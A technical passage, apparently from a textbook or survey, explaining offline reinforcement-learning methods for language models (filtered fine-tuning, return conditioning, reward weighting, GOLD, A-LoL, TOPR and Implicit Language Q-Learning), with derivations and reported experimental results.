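Zhou and colleagues are right mathematically that, for the whole-response objective, only the soft values give the optimum in general. But *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) is still ambiguous, because it gives the closed-form solution with a $Q^*$ without stating which policy continues the text.

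The correct target may not be worth its extra difficulty. The second and third rows lose only about 0.01 here, and a poor estimate of the soft value could easily lose more, because an average of $\exp(r/\eta)$ depends heavily on rare, high-reward continuations. On the right branch of the tree, the true soft value at $\eta=0.1$ is 0.70. An estimate from ten sampled continuations is 0 if none succeeds, which happens 60% of the time, and 0.77 if exactly one succeeds.

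The formula also requires continuations from the reference model, but logs often contain text from other sources. If the people who wrote the log chose "good" after B nine times in ten, averaging over their texts would value B at 0.97 instead of 0.83. The steered model would then choose B too often, because the estimate overstates how easily it produces good continuations.

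## Filtering, conditioning on and weighting the logged text

The simplest offline methods need no values for individual tokens. They keep the loss of supervised fine-tuning and change how much each logged text counts towards it. If text $i$ has weight $w_i$, the loss is

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_i w_i\sum_t\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}).$$

Suppose the weights are never negative and depend only on the prompt and the response. For each prompt, the loss is then proportional to the cross-entropy between $\pi$ and the distribution $\mu(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$, rescaled to add up to 1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training approaches

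$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid x)\,w(x,y).$$

Choosing a weight therefore means choosing a target policy, which is an improved version of the policy that produced the logged text. The reference model does not appear in the formula, but training starts from it, and this matters a great deal when data are limited.

The soup log contains four descriptions: "Pleasantly warm" (37.5% of the log, score 6), "Pleasantly wet" (12.5%, score 2), "Surprisingly smoky" (10%, score 10) and "Surprisingly cold" (40%, score 0). Different weights give these targets:

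| Method | Weight | "Pleasantly warm" | "Surprisingly smoky" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the log | 1 | 38% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Keeping scores of 6 or more | 1 or 0 | 79% | 21% | 6.8 |
| Exponential weighting, η = 3 | exp(r/η) | 45% | 45% | 7.3 |
| Positive advantage | max(r − 3.5, 0) | 59% | 41% | 7.6 |
| Asking for a score of 10 | 1 if r = 10, else 0 | 0% | 100% | 10 |

### Keeping the best texts

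Filtered fine-tuning gives a weight of 1 to texts that score at or above a threshold and 0 to the rest. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applies the threshold to a document's average reward. The target policy is the behaviour policy conditioned on the text meeting the threshold. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the target policy always succeeds on any prompt where the behaviour policy sometimes does.

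A higher threshold gives the model better text to learn from, but less of it. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tried several thresholds on simulated robots. For a walking robot with data from a mediocre policy, copying all the data scored 77.3, the best 25% scored 80.9 and the best 10% scored 78.8. A value-based method scored 79.2. *Decision Transformer* points out that the only way to find the best threshold is to run the resulting policies, which an offline learner cannot do.

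Filtering can also apply to whole dialogues. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, a student model worked through mathematics problems with a teacher model that had the answers. The researchers kept the dialogues that ended in a correct solution and trained the student on its own turns. Online reinforcement learning improved the student's use of feedback much more than training on the filtered dialogues did. Part of the difference may come from fresh data, since the researchers filtered only once while the online method kept producing new dialogues.

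### Asking for a high reward

Instead of discarding the low-scoring texts, we can put each text's reward in front of it as a label and train on everything. To generate, we supply a high label. The objective is the ordinary loss with the return $g$ as an extra input:

$$-\sum_i\sum_t\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t},\,g_i).$$

Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues built for games and robots, inserts the remaining return (the sum of future rewards) before each state-action pair. When the trained model acts, the software starts with a requested return and subtracts each reward as it arrives.

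Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that this training reaches with unlimited data:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\mu(g\mid s,a)}{P_\mu(g\mid s)}.$$

Conditioning on a reward of $g$ changes each token's probability according to how often the log's writers went on to earn exactly $g$ after choosing it. For a single response with one reward at the end, multiplying these adjusted probabilities along the text gives $\mu(y\mid x,\,r=g)$, the same target as filtering for texts with reward $g$. Unlike filtering, conditioning also trains the model on the other texts, which may teach it the subject matter and how wording varies with the label.

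The formula is defined only for returns that appear in the log. If no logged soup description has a return of 12, requesting 12 gives zero divided by zero, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Even so, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes setting the initial requested return above the theoretical maximum as the general practice.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far the policy can fall short of the request. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest probability, over starting states, that the behaviour policy earns the requested return. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest probability that an action has an unexpected result, and $H$ the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The expected shortfall is at most

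$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Within a single response, $\varepsilon$ is zero if the reward isn't noisy, so the policy earns the reward we request as long as $\alpha$ is above zero. But with a finite log, a small $\alpha$ means few examples to learn from.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark* (2022), brought reward labels to language models. They sort texts by reward into equal groups, usually five, and put a special token for the group in front of each text. Training raises the likelihood of the text given its token, with a penalty of $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ at each step. The two distributions inside this divergence are in the opposite order from the penalty in the KL-regularised objective, which changes the target. On a fixed pool of texts, the optimum for group $k$ is an average,

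$$\pi(a\mid s,k)=\frac{\mu_k(a\mid s)+\eta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}{1+\eta},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the behaviour policy restricted to that group. A token that never occurs in the best group thus keeps a share $\eta/(1+\eta)$ of its reference probability.

Quark is only partly offline, because after each round of training the model writes new texts under the highest label and adds them to the pool. Lu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, an early language model, with an automatic toxicity score as the reward. Quark reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for the online algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). This shows that reward labels can steer text, but the test doesn't establish whether a fixed log would have been enough.

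### Weighting by exponentiated reward

Reward-weighted regression uses every text but gives better ones more weight, with $w=\exp(r/\eta)$. Its target is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}}{Z(x)},$$

the behaviour policy tilted by reward. This is the KL-regularised optimum with $\mu$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it trades reward against divergence from the log's writers. It matches the optimum for the reference model only if that model wrote the log or imitates it perfectly.

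*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) subtracts a value estimate from the return and weights each action by $\exp\big((G_t-V(s_t))/\eta\big)$. As in one-step improvement, the subtraction does not change the target, but with limited data it keeps easy prompts, where every response scores well, from dominating the loss.

Two implementations with the same name can have different target policies, depending on whether $G_t$ is the return that the logged text earned or an average over continuations. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) describes the advantage in terms of the expected return under the policy that generated the data, which gives one-step improvement. If the exponent instead uses each text's own return, the target for a single response is the tilted policy above.

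In practice, the trouble with exponential weights is that a few texts can outweigh all the others. Suppose a log has 100 responses to one prompt, of which one earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The *effective sample size*,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

estimates how many equally weighted responses would be as informative as the weighted set.

| 1/η | Weight of the success | Share of total weight on failures | Effective sample size |
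|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 93% | 74 |
| 4 | 55 | 64% | 7.7 |
| 6 | 403 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 3% | 1.1 |

At $1/\eta=4$ the target policy still fails 64% of the time, even though the effective sample size is already much smaller than the log. At $1/\eta=8$ the target rarely fails, but training amounts to copying one response, including its typos and irrelevant details. No setting in between avoids both problems. More data helps, since a log with 10,000 such responses and 100 successes would have an effective sample size of about 107 at $1/\eta=8$. But most real logs have only one or two responses per prompt, so the model has to generalize from other prompts.

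### GOLD and the most probable wording

In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, Pang and He (2020) let the weights on the logged text depend on the model being trained. They start from the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change a model's parameters to increase expected reward. Its usual form is an average over texts that the current model writes. Using logged texts instead requires giving each one an *importance weight*, the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the behaviour policy.

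For a whole response this ratio is a product over tokens, and it varies wildly. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and if each has a ratio of 0.9, it is about 0.00003. Pang and He use one ratio per token instead. They don't know the behaviour policy either, so they treat its probability as a constant. Their method, GOLD, has the gradient

$$\sum_i\sum_t \pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\,\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\,\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

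The data are human-written examples without ratings. $\hat Q$ is computed from the probabilities that an ordinary fine-tuned model assigns to the logged token and the next few tokens.

Since $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, following this gradient increases a weighted sum of probabilities, whereas supervised fine-tuning increases a sum of log-probabilities. With unlimited data, the objective in state $s$ is $\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\hat Q(s,a)\pi(a\mid s)$, where $\hat Q$ is averaged over the logged continuations. This is linear in $\pi$, so the best policy puts all its probability on the token with the largest $\mu(a\mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$. If people continue a sentence with "warm" 60% of the time and "hot" 40% of the time, and both have the same $\hat Q$, fine-tuning copies these proportions, while GOLD always writes "warm". In practice, Pang and He set a minimum for the weights, which weakens this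 effect.

GOLD's results fit this target. On a task of writing questions about a passage, it raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human-written answer, from 14.2 to 16.1. Perplexity, which rises as a model gives human text less probability, rose from 29 to 158. The trained model also depended less on the decoding method. With tokens drawn at random from the 20 most probable, it scored 15.4 on development data, against 10.1 for the fine-tuned model. GOLD suits tasks where one good answer is enough, such as translation, but is a poor choice where variety matters.

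### A-LoL and whole responses

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, treat the whole response as a single action. Their method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL), starts with a reference model that they have fine-tuned on the log, and compares each logged reward with what this model would be expected to earn on the same prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[A(x,y)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right],\qquad A(x,y)=r(x,y)-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x).$$

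The method then discards every response whose advantage isn't positive. To estimate $V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, Baheti and colleagues train a small network on top of the frozen reference model, using responses that the reference model generates for validation prompts. The method therefore needs a small amount of new text and a program that can score it.

Without the ratio, the target is $\mu(y\mid x)\max(A(x,y),0)$, rescaled to add up to 1. With the ratio, and with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equal to $\mu$, the objective is linear in $\pi$, and the best policy always produces the response with the highest advantage. Baheti and colleagues found the unrestricted ratio unstable, so they clip it to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Clipping keeps the weights within these factors of the weights without the ratio, so the two targets are close. The pseudocode also samples texts in proportion to their advantage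 and then weights them by it again, which makes the effective weight roughly the advantage squared.

The main experiment used about 143,000 training conversations between people and an assistant, each with two final responses and a human judgement of which was better. The reference model was LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. A-LoL and the other reward-based methods trained only on the preferred responses, scored by a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. A larger reward model scored the results on 8,200 test conversations. These are averages over three training runs:

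| Method | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred responses | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighting by reward | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| GOLD with a reward for the whole response | 54.5 | 44.2 |
| A-LoL without the ratio | 56.4 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL with a KL penalty instead of the ratio | 57.9 | 44.0 |
| DPO, which trains on preference pairs | 58.6 | 66.7 |
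| PPO, which trains online | 48.0 | 16.9 |

More than half of A-LoL's gain over the reference model came from training longer on responses that people had preferred. Comparing rewards with the reference model's expected reward added a few more points and discarded about a third of the data. The ratio added only about one point, which is expected because the two targets are similar. PPO's low score is weak evidence about online learning in general, because this run settled into very short, safe replies.

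Baheti and colleagues also had people compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in the test set. For safety, a version of A-LoL with one ratio per token won 63% of 49 comparisons and DPO won 54% of 43. For helpfulness, A-LoL won 54% of 127 and DPO won 48% of 138. These samples are too small to show which method is better.

In a second experiment, Baheti and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter chatbot on either 88,000 upvoted or 87,000 downvoted Reddit replies. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as fluency and safety. Compared with a reference model that copied the replies, A-LoL with a ratio per token raised the reward from 2.93 to 3.28 on the upvoted data and from 2.87 to 3.18 on the downvoted data. The chatbot trained with A-LoL on downvoted replies therefore scored higher than the model that copied upvoted ones. They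 conclude that A-LoL can extract useful training signal from bad data. But the two reference models scored almost the same, so the downvoted replies were hardly worse by this reward.

### Good parts of different texts

All these methods evaluate the opening of a logged text by how that text ended. Suppose a shop has logs from two chatbots. The first needs only one question to identify the fault but always recommends the wrong repair. The second asks ten questions and recommends the right one. If each question loses 1 point and a successful repair earns 10, the first bot's chats score −1 and the second's score 0. A chat with one question and the right repair would score 9, but these two bots would never produce one, however much data was logged. Filtering for the highest scores therefore copies the second bot, and conditioning on a score of 9 asks the model for a result that no logged chat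 achieved.

Researchers call the missing ability *stitching*. A value function can provide it by learning from the second bot's transcript that a known fault can lead to a successful repair, then crediting the first bot's question with that value. This is bootstrapping, which Implicit Language Q-Learning relies on. With text, it works only if the network treats the two transcripts as having reached a similar point, because texts that differ early never reach an identical state later.

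A method that lacks stitching can still outperform the policies that made the data. Filtering the soup log at 6, for example, nearly doubles the average score, although the target policy cannot do better than the best complete texts in the log. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) therefore makes too strong a claim when it equates the lack of stitching with an inability to outperform those policies. It also notes that some modified methods have shown a degree of stitching in experiments.

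Good combinations may also be too rare in the log to find. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with $H$ steps in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, a good step earns 1, but the logged policy takes it only a tenth of the time. On the worse branch, a good step earns 0.5, and the logged policy takes it half the time. Middling totals are far more common on the worse branch, so conditioning on one favours that branch. Only conditioning on a total above $H/2$ favours the better branch, and the log reaches such a total at most once in $10^{H/2}$ runs, or once in ten billion for 20 steps. A method that estimates the value of individual steps needs only enough examples of each step.

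### Luck in the other speaker's replies

A good outcome in a dialogue may depend more on the other speaker than on the model. In the earlier example, A always earns 0.6, while B earns 1 or 0 depending on the customer's reply and averages 0.5, so A is the better choice. But every logged chat with a reward of 1 used B, so filtering for that reward, or conditioning on it, produces a policy that always chooses B. Weighting the chats exponentially by reward causes the same error, but less severely.

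Paster, McIlraith and Ba show this with a gambling task in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). One safe action always earns 1, and two gambles lose on average but sometimes earn 1 or more. The logged policy picks each action a third of the time. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took a gamble whose average return is −2.5. A policy that copies these runs earns $\tfrac23\times1-\tfrac13\times2.5\approx-0.17$ on average. More data can't correct this, because selecting the runs that earned 1 removes those in which the same gamble lost.

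In Paster and colleagues' experiments, Decision Transformer scored at best −0.02 on this task, while a value-based method, which averages over outcomes, scored the full 1.0. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the logged runs into groups that contain no information about the environment's random outcomes, then labels each run with its group's average return. Against a randomised opponent in Connect Four, ESPER scored 0.99, Decision Transformer 0.80 and the value-based method 0.61, so learning values does not guarantee success either. None of these tasks used text, though Paster and colleagues say conversation has the same problem.

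How much this matters depends on where the reward comes from. In A-LoL's experiments, automatic scorers rated the response itself, so the other speaker's next reply had no influence on the reward. That speaker's replies can affect the reward much more when the log records sales or repairs at the end of a conversation.

### Learning from bad texts

With weights that are never negative, a bad text can at most be ignored. Policy gradients can use it as an example of what to avoid. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain what goes wrong when the standard algorithm, REINFORCE, runs on fixed data. With rewards of 1 and −1, it maximises

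$$\sum_{\text{good }y}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)-\sum_{\text{bad }y}\mu(y)\log\pi(y).$$

The second sum has no limit because the logarithm of a bad text's probability goes to minus infinity as that probability approaches zero. Training can therefore always improve the objective by making the text even less likely, whatever the effect on the rest of the model. Online training avoids this problem because the model stops receiving a penalty for a text once it stops generating it.

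Their method, TOPR, restores this effect with an importance weight on the bad texts only:

$$\sum_{\text{good }y}\mu(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)+\sum_{\text{bad }y}\mu(y)\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},1\right)r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

Good texts get the usual fine-tuning update. A bad text loses weight as it becomes less likely than it was under the behaviour policy, so one that is now ten times less likely has a tenth of its original weight.

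With rewards of 1 and −1, unlimited data and a flexible model, TOPR has the same target as filtering. Both give the bad texts zero probability and the good texts probability proportional to $\mu$. Any advantage from training on the bad texts must therefore come from how a limited model generalises from limited data.

Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems, then trained on this fixed set in a single pass. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first but then collapsed, and most of its answers lacked the required format. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but produced a much less accurate model than TOPR did. They also trained a model to check solutions to harder problems. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 71%, partly because the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34% to 1%.

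The balance between good and bad texts also mattered. Subtracting a *baseline* $c$ from every reward gives good texts a weight of $1-c$ and bad ones a weight of $1+c$. In online learning this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but with fixed data it acts like changing the proportion of good texts. If half the texts are good, setting $c=0.8$ has the same effect as reducing that share to 10%. TOPR worked best when the effective share of good texts was about 10–20%.

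However, the model itself generated these logs, so Le Roux and colleagues could compute $\mu(y)$ exactly. For human-written text, $\mu(y)$ is unknown. A-LoL estimates it with a model fitted to the log, and GOLD replaces it with a constant. Either substitute can be badly wrong for an individual text.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of REINFORCE that compares each response with the average reward for its prompt. Anand and colleagues used essentially this comparison on human-written programs, where training eventually collapsed. Yao and colleagues show that this method can reach the wrong answer even with unlimited data. In their example, three actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and the log contains them in proportions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.58. Each action is reinforced in proportion to its share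 of the log times its reward above that average. This gives $0.6\times0.22=0.132$ for the middle action and only $0.1\times0.42=0.042$ for the best one, so the policy converges to the middle action because it is more common in the log.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, removing the importance weights made almost no difference, while removing clipping led to collapse. This may be consistent with Le Roux and colleagues' use of importance weights to stabilise training, because clipping also limits the influence of bad responses. It ignores a token in a bad response once the token's probability has fallen far enough below its original level, whereas Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, reduces the influence of bad responses gradually. When training used only data from the initial model, Yao and colleagues still found that faster learning was less stable.

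Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which updates of this kind leave the best policy in place once training has found it. They prove that there are only two possibilities. One uses importance weights for whole responses, with the enormous variance described above. The other uses a KL penalty and a particular baseline. At the KL-regularised optimum,

$$r(x,y)-\eta\log\frac{\pi^\eta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=V^\eta(x)$$

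for every response that the reference model can write. If we use the left-hand side as the reward and subtract its average over the logged responses to the same prompt, the result is zero for each of them, and training stops there whoever wrote the log. Unlike exponential weighting, this update aims at an improved version of the reference model. The argument fails in dialogue, because the equation no longer holds for each separate conversation when the other speaker's replies are random.

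This guarantee requires a log that covers what every candidate policy would write. Lowering the baseline by a constant weakens the requirement. Cao and colleagues show that this shift adds a term to the update for ordinary fine-tuning on the log, which keeps the policy close to texts with known rewards. With a suitably small shift, the learned policy competes with any policy that the log covers well. Le Roux and colleagues got their best results by shifting weight the other way, towards the bad texts, but TOPR limits the damage those texts can do. The update that Cao and colleagues analyse has no such limit, and it needs at least two scored responses to each prompt, which many logs of ordinary use don't contain.

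## Implicit Language Q-Learning

Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) can in principle combine a good question from one logged conversation with a good repair from another, because it learns a value for every token by bootstrapping. Filtering and weighting can't do this because they score each logged text by how it ended. Snell and colleagues developed ILQL by adapting implicit Q-learning to text. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced the original, general algorithm.

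Q-learning normally bootstraps from the maximum estimated value over all possible next tokens, which favours tokens that are absent from the dataset and have overestimated values. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) instead approximates this maximum with a regression on only the tokens in the dataset.

### An expectile in place of a maximum

Ordinary regression fits an average because it penalises an estimate equally for being too high or too low. *Expectile regression* penalises the two errors unequally. With a setting $\tau$ between 0 and 1, it estimates the value of a state as

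$$V(s)=\arg\min_m\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[L_\tau(Q(s,a)-m)\big],\qquad L_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u^2 & u\ge 0\\(1-\tau)u^2 & u<0.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.9$, a squared error counts nine times as much when the estimate is too low as when it is too high. The estimate therefore settles towards the upper end of the logged values.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the logged tokens in some state are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The expected loss is $\tau p(1-m)^2+(1-\tau)(1-p)m^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

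$$m=\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}.$$

If a tenth of the tokens are worth 1, the estimates are:

| τ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

At $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average, so the method learns the behaviour policy's values, and steering with them is one-step improvement. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest logged value, which is the value of the support-constrained optimum. Snell and colleagues used settings from 0.6 to 0.9, so their values lie between these two targets and are often closer to the average when good tokens are rare.

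Expectile regression works on real text only because the network gives similar contexts similar values. $V$ therefore reflects the tokens that people wrote after many similar texts. A network that memorised every context would have only one logged token to learn from in each, so $V$ would equal that token's value at any $\tau$.

Generalisation also keeps ILQL from overvaluing an action because of lucky customer answers. In the earlier example, B ends the model's turn and the customer answers "good" or "bad" with equal probability. ILQL fits $Q$ with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the customer's answers and gives B a value of 0.5. The expectile then applies only to the model's own choices. If the network instead memorises individual conversations, it learns a value of 1 for B in some and 0 in others, and the expectile gives more weight to the 1s.

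Raising $\tau$ brings the estimate closer to a maximum, but also makes training depend more on a few high values, some of which are errors. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high $\tau$ cut implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2% in non-language tests.

### The networks and the full loss

ILQL starts from three copies of a pretrained language model. The procedure is:

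1. Fine-tune one copy to imitate the log. This is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it also serves as an estimate of the behaviour policy.
2. Give another copy three small output networks, called *heads*. Two Q heads each produce a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a V head produces one number for the text so far.
3. Keep the last copy as a *target network*. After each training update, move its weights 0.5% of the way towards those of the value network, so that it trails behind by roughly 200 updates.
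4. Train the value network on logged texts with the loss below.
5. When generating, add $(Q-V)/\eta$ to the reference model's log-probability for each token, and rescale the results into probabilities.

For a Q head with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\sum_t\Big[\underbrace{\big(r_t+\gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1})-Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2}_{\text{trains }Q}+\underbrace{L_\tau\big(\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-V_\theta(s_t)\big)}_{\text{trains }V}-\underbrace{\alpha\log\frac{e^{Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_\theta(s_t,a')}}}_{\text{conservative term}}\Big].$$

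The Q part turns the Bellman equation into a regression that fits the value of a logged token to its reward plus the value of the text that follows. The V part is the expectile regression, whose input $\hat Q$ is the lower of the estimates from the target network's two Q heads. The lower estimate is used because an expectile above 0.5 favours overestimates, and both heads are less likely to overestimate the same token than one head alone. The target network also keeps $V$ from being fitted to estimates that change with every update.

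Each round of fitting $Q$ to $V$ and $V$ to the higher values of $Q$ is another policy improvement step. The model generates no text during training, and a transformer can compute the loss for every token of a logged text in one pass.

### The conservative term

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that offline learning can improve "without explicitly maximizing over unsupported actions". This is true of training, where the Q and V parts of the loss involve only logged tokens. But the decoding rule uses $Q$ for every token in the vocabulary, so an untested token with a badly wrong value can still get into the text.

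Snell and colleagues added a loss term from *conservative Q-learning*, an offline method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. For tokens, this term is the usual cross-entropy loss of a language model, with Q-values as the scores. It raises the value of each logged token relative to all other tokens.

We can work out how much it distorts the values. Let $\mu$ be a token's frequency in the log, $p$ its share when we apply a softmax to the Q-values, and $y$ the value that the Q part alone would give it. The two parts balance at

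$$Q=y+\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1-\frac{p}{\mu}\right).$$

If a token makes up 1% of the log but 5% of the softmax, its $Q$-value falls by $2\alpha$, while a common token's $Q$-value can rise by at most $\alpha/2$. The $Q$-value of a token that never appears in the log has no balancing point, so training keeps lowering it, but more slowly as the token's share of the softmax shrinks. The trained $Q$ therefore partly reflects how common a token is in the log.

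This probably explains an odd pattern in the results. Snell and colleagues tried decoding with $Q$ alone, always taking the token with the highest value. This gave some of their best scores on dialogues about pictures with $\alpha=1$, but it lost every game on human games of Wordle with $\alpha=0.0001$. They report that this method needed careful tuning of $\alpha$, while almost any small value worked once they added the reference model back.

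The conservative term isn't a full substitute for the expectile. Snell and colleagues replaced the expectile with a true maximum over the vocabulary and kept the network otherwise identical, which left the conservative term as the main safeguard. On the picture dialogues with a penalty for yes/no answers, this version's best score was −7.32, compared with −5.57 for ILQL. Raising or lowering $\alpha$ tenfold from its best setting lowered the score to −10 or worse.

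### Why several steps of improvement can matter

In the film-review example, the best reviews share the opening "The movie wasn't" with the bad ones. Suppose every review beginning "The movie was" scores 6, while one in ten beginning "The movie wasn't" scores 10 and the rest score 0. A one-step method gives "wasn't" a value of 1, the average of those scores, and so avoids it. A method that assumes the later words will be chosen well gives it a value of 10.

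Whether ILQL chooses "was" or "wasn't" depends on $\tau$. If a single token after "wasn't" decides how the review turns out, the formula above gives "wasn't" a value of 5 at $\tau=0.9$, and ILQL chooses "was" unless $\tau$ exceeds about 0.93. If the same one-in-ten chance is instead spread over two tokens, each of which goes the right way 32% of the time, the expectile raises the estimate twice, and "wasn't" has a value of 6.5 at $\tau=0.9$. How much ILQL's estimate favors a good ending therefore depends partly on how many separate choices lead to it.

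Snell and colleagues tested this idea on Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses at a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, colours show which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. Each wrong guess costs 1 point. They built a log from three artificial players:

- A strong player, who always chose the most informative word, supplied 9% of the games.
- A bad player, who copied the strong player's first two guesses and then kept repeating them, supplied 45.5%.
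- A mediocre player, who guessed at random half the time and otherwise chose a random word that fitted the clues, supplied the other 45.5%.

Only about one in six games with the strong opening therefore continued well. The one-step values favoured the mediocre player's moves, while ILQL more often valued the strong moves more highly. The log was built to produce this contrast, so the test shows that ILQL can make more than one step of improvement but doesn't measure how often real text requires it.

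A more natural test used 214,930 games posted on Twitter. The posts showed only the colours, so the researchers filled in matching words from a list of 200. ILQL scored −2.13, the one-step method −2.23, filtered fine-tuning −2.38 and plain fine-tuning −2.61. The one-step method therefore achieved about four fifths of ILQL's improvement over plain fine-tuning. ILQL's lead over the one-step method depended on the choice of $\tau$. At $\tau=0.9$, its best score was −2.26, slightly below the one-step method's.

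### Asking questions about a picture

The main dialogue test was Visual Dialogue, a game in which the model asks questions about a picture it can't see and another model answers. Snell and colleagues trained on human conversations under the original reward and the two relabelled ones, one of which penalises yes/no answers and the other a wider set of uninformative answers. Their one-step method differs from ILQL only in the expectile, which is set to $\tau=0.5$.

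| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One-step | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

On the original reward, the four methods score within the margin of error of each other, and filtering scores highest. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the human questioners already being close to optimal at that task. With the penalties added, the same conversations are poor examples to imitate, and learning values helps a great deal. The one-step method again accounts for most of that gain. Under the yes/no penalty, it improves on plain fine-tuning by 4.94 points, and ILQL adds another 0.34, a little under two standard errors. Under the wider penalty, ILQL adds a more convincing 1.06 points to the one-step method's score.

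Even these margins slightly overstate ILQL's advantage. Each figure is the best result among the settings tried, and Snell and colleagues tried twelve settings of ILQL but only four of the one-step method. They chose between settings by running the finished policies with the simulated answerer, which someone who has only logged data can't do. The score of −5.57 also came from decoding with $Q$ alone. The best score with the reference model included, as the method is usually described, was −5.69.

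The model learned to avoid yes/no questions, but it didn't always ask useful ones. In one published example under the wider penalty, it asks for the colour of people's shirts and pants, then asks for both again. The model trained under the wider penalty scored −5.42 on the plain yes/no penalty, slightly better than the model trained on that penalty, so training on a stricter reward may sometimes work better.

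Snell and colleagues also compared ways to turn the same learned values into a policy. The original implicit Q-learning trains a new policy on the log, weighting each action by its exponentiated advantage. With a guidance strength $1/\eta$ of 4, this scored −5.96 under the yes/no penalty. At 8 and 16 it scored −11.75 and −12.11, worse than plain fine-tuning. At a strength of 16, an advantage of 0.5 multiplies a token's weight by about 3,000, so training probably depended on very few tokens, as in the effective sample size example. Adjusting the reference model during decoding avoids this problem because it doesn't train on the weights. It scored −6.65, −5.92 and −5.69 at strengths of 4, 8 and 16. A third option, GOLD with the learned values, scored −7.58.

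### Reddit comments and lost variety

When the reward penalised toxic Reddit comments, ILQL and the one-step method both scored a perfect 0, while filtered fine-tuning scored −0.74 and plain fine-tuning scored −3.51. In a small study, 41 raters found no toxic comments among 164 from ILQL and 159 from the one-step method, but found 12 among 158 from the filtered model.

The perfect scores came at a price that the headline figures hide. *Entropy* measures how varied a model's output is, here in units called nats:

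| Method | Strength 1/η | Toxicity reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | – | −3.51 | 138 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | – | −0.74 | 81 |
| One-step | 4 | −0.34 | 111 |
| ILQL | 4 | −0.47 | 151 |
| ILQL | 8 | −0.12 | 79 |
| One-step | 16 | 0.00 | 4.4 |
| ILQL | 32 | 0.00 | 2.0 |

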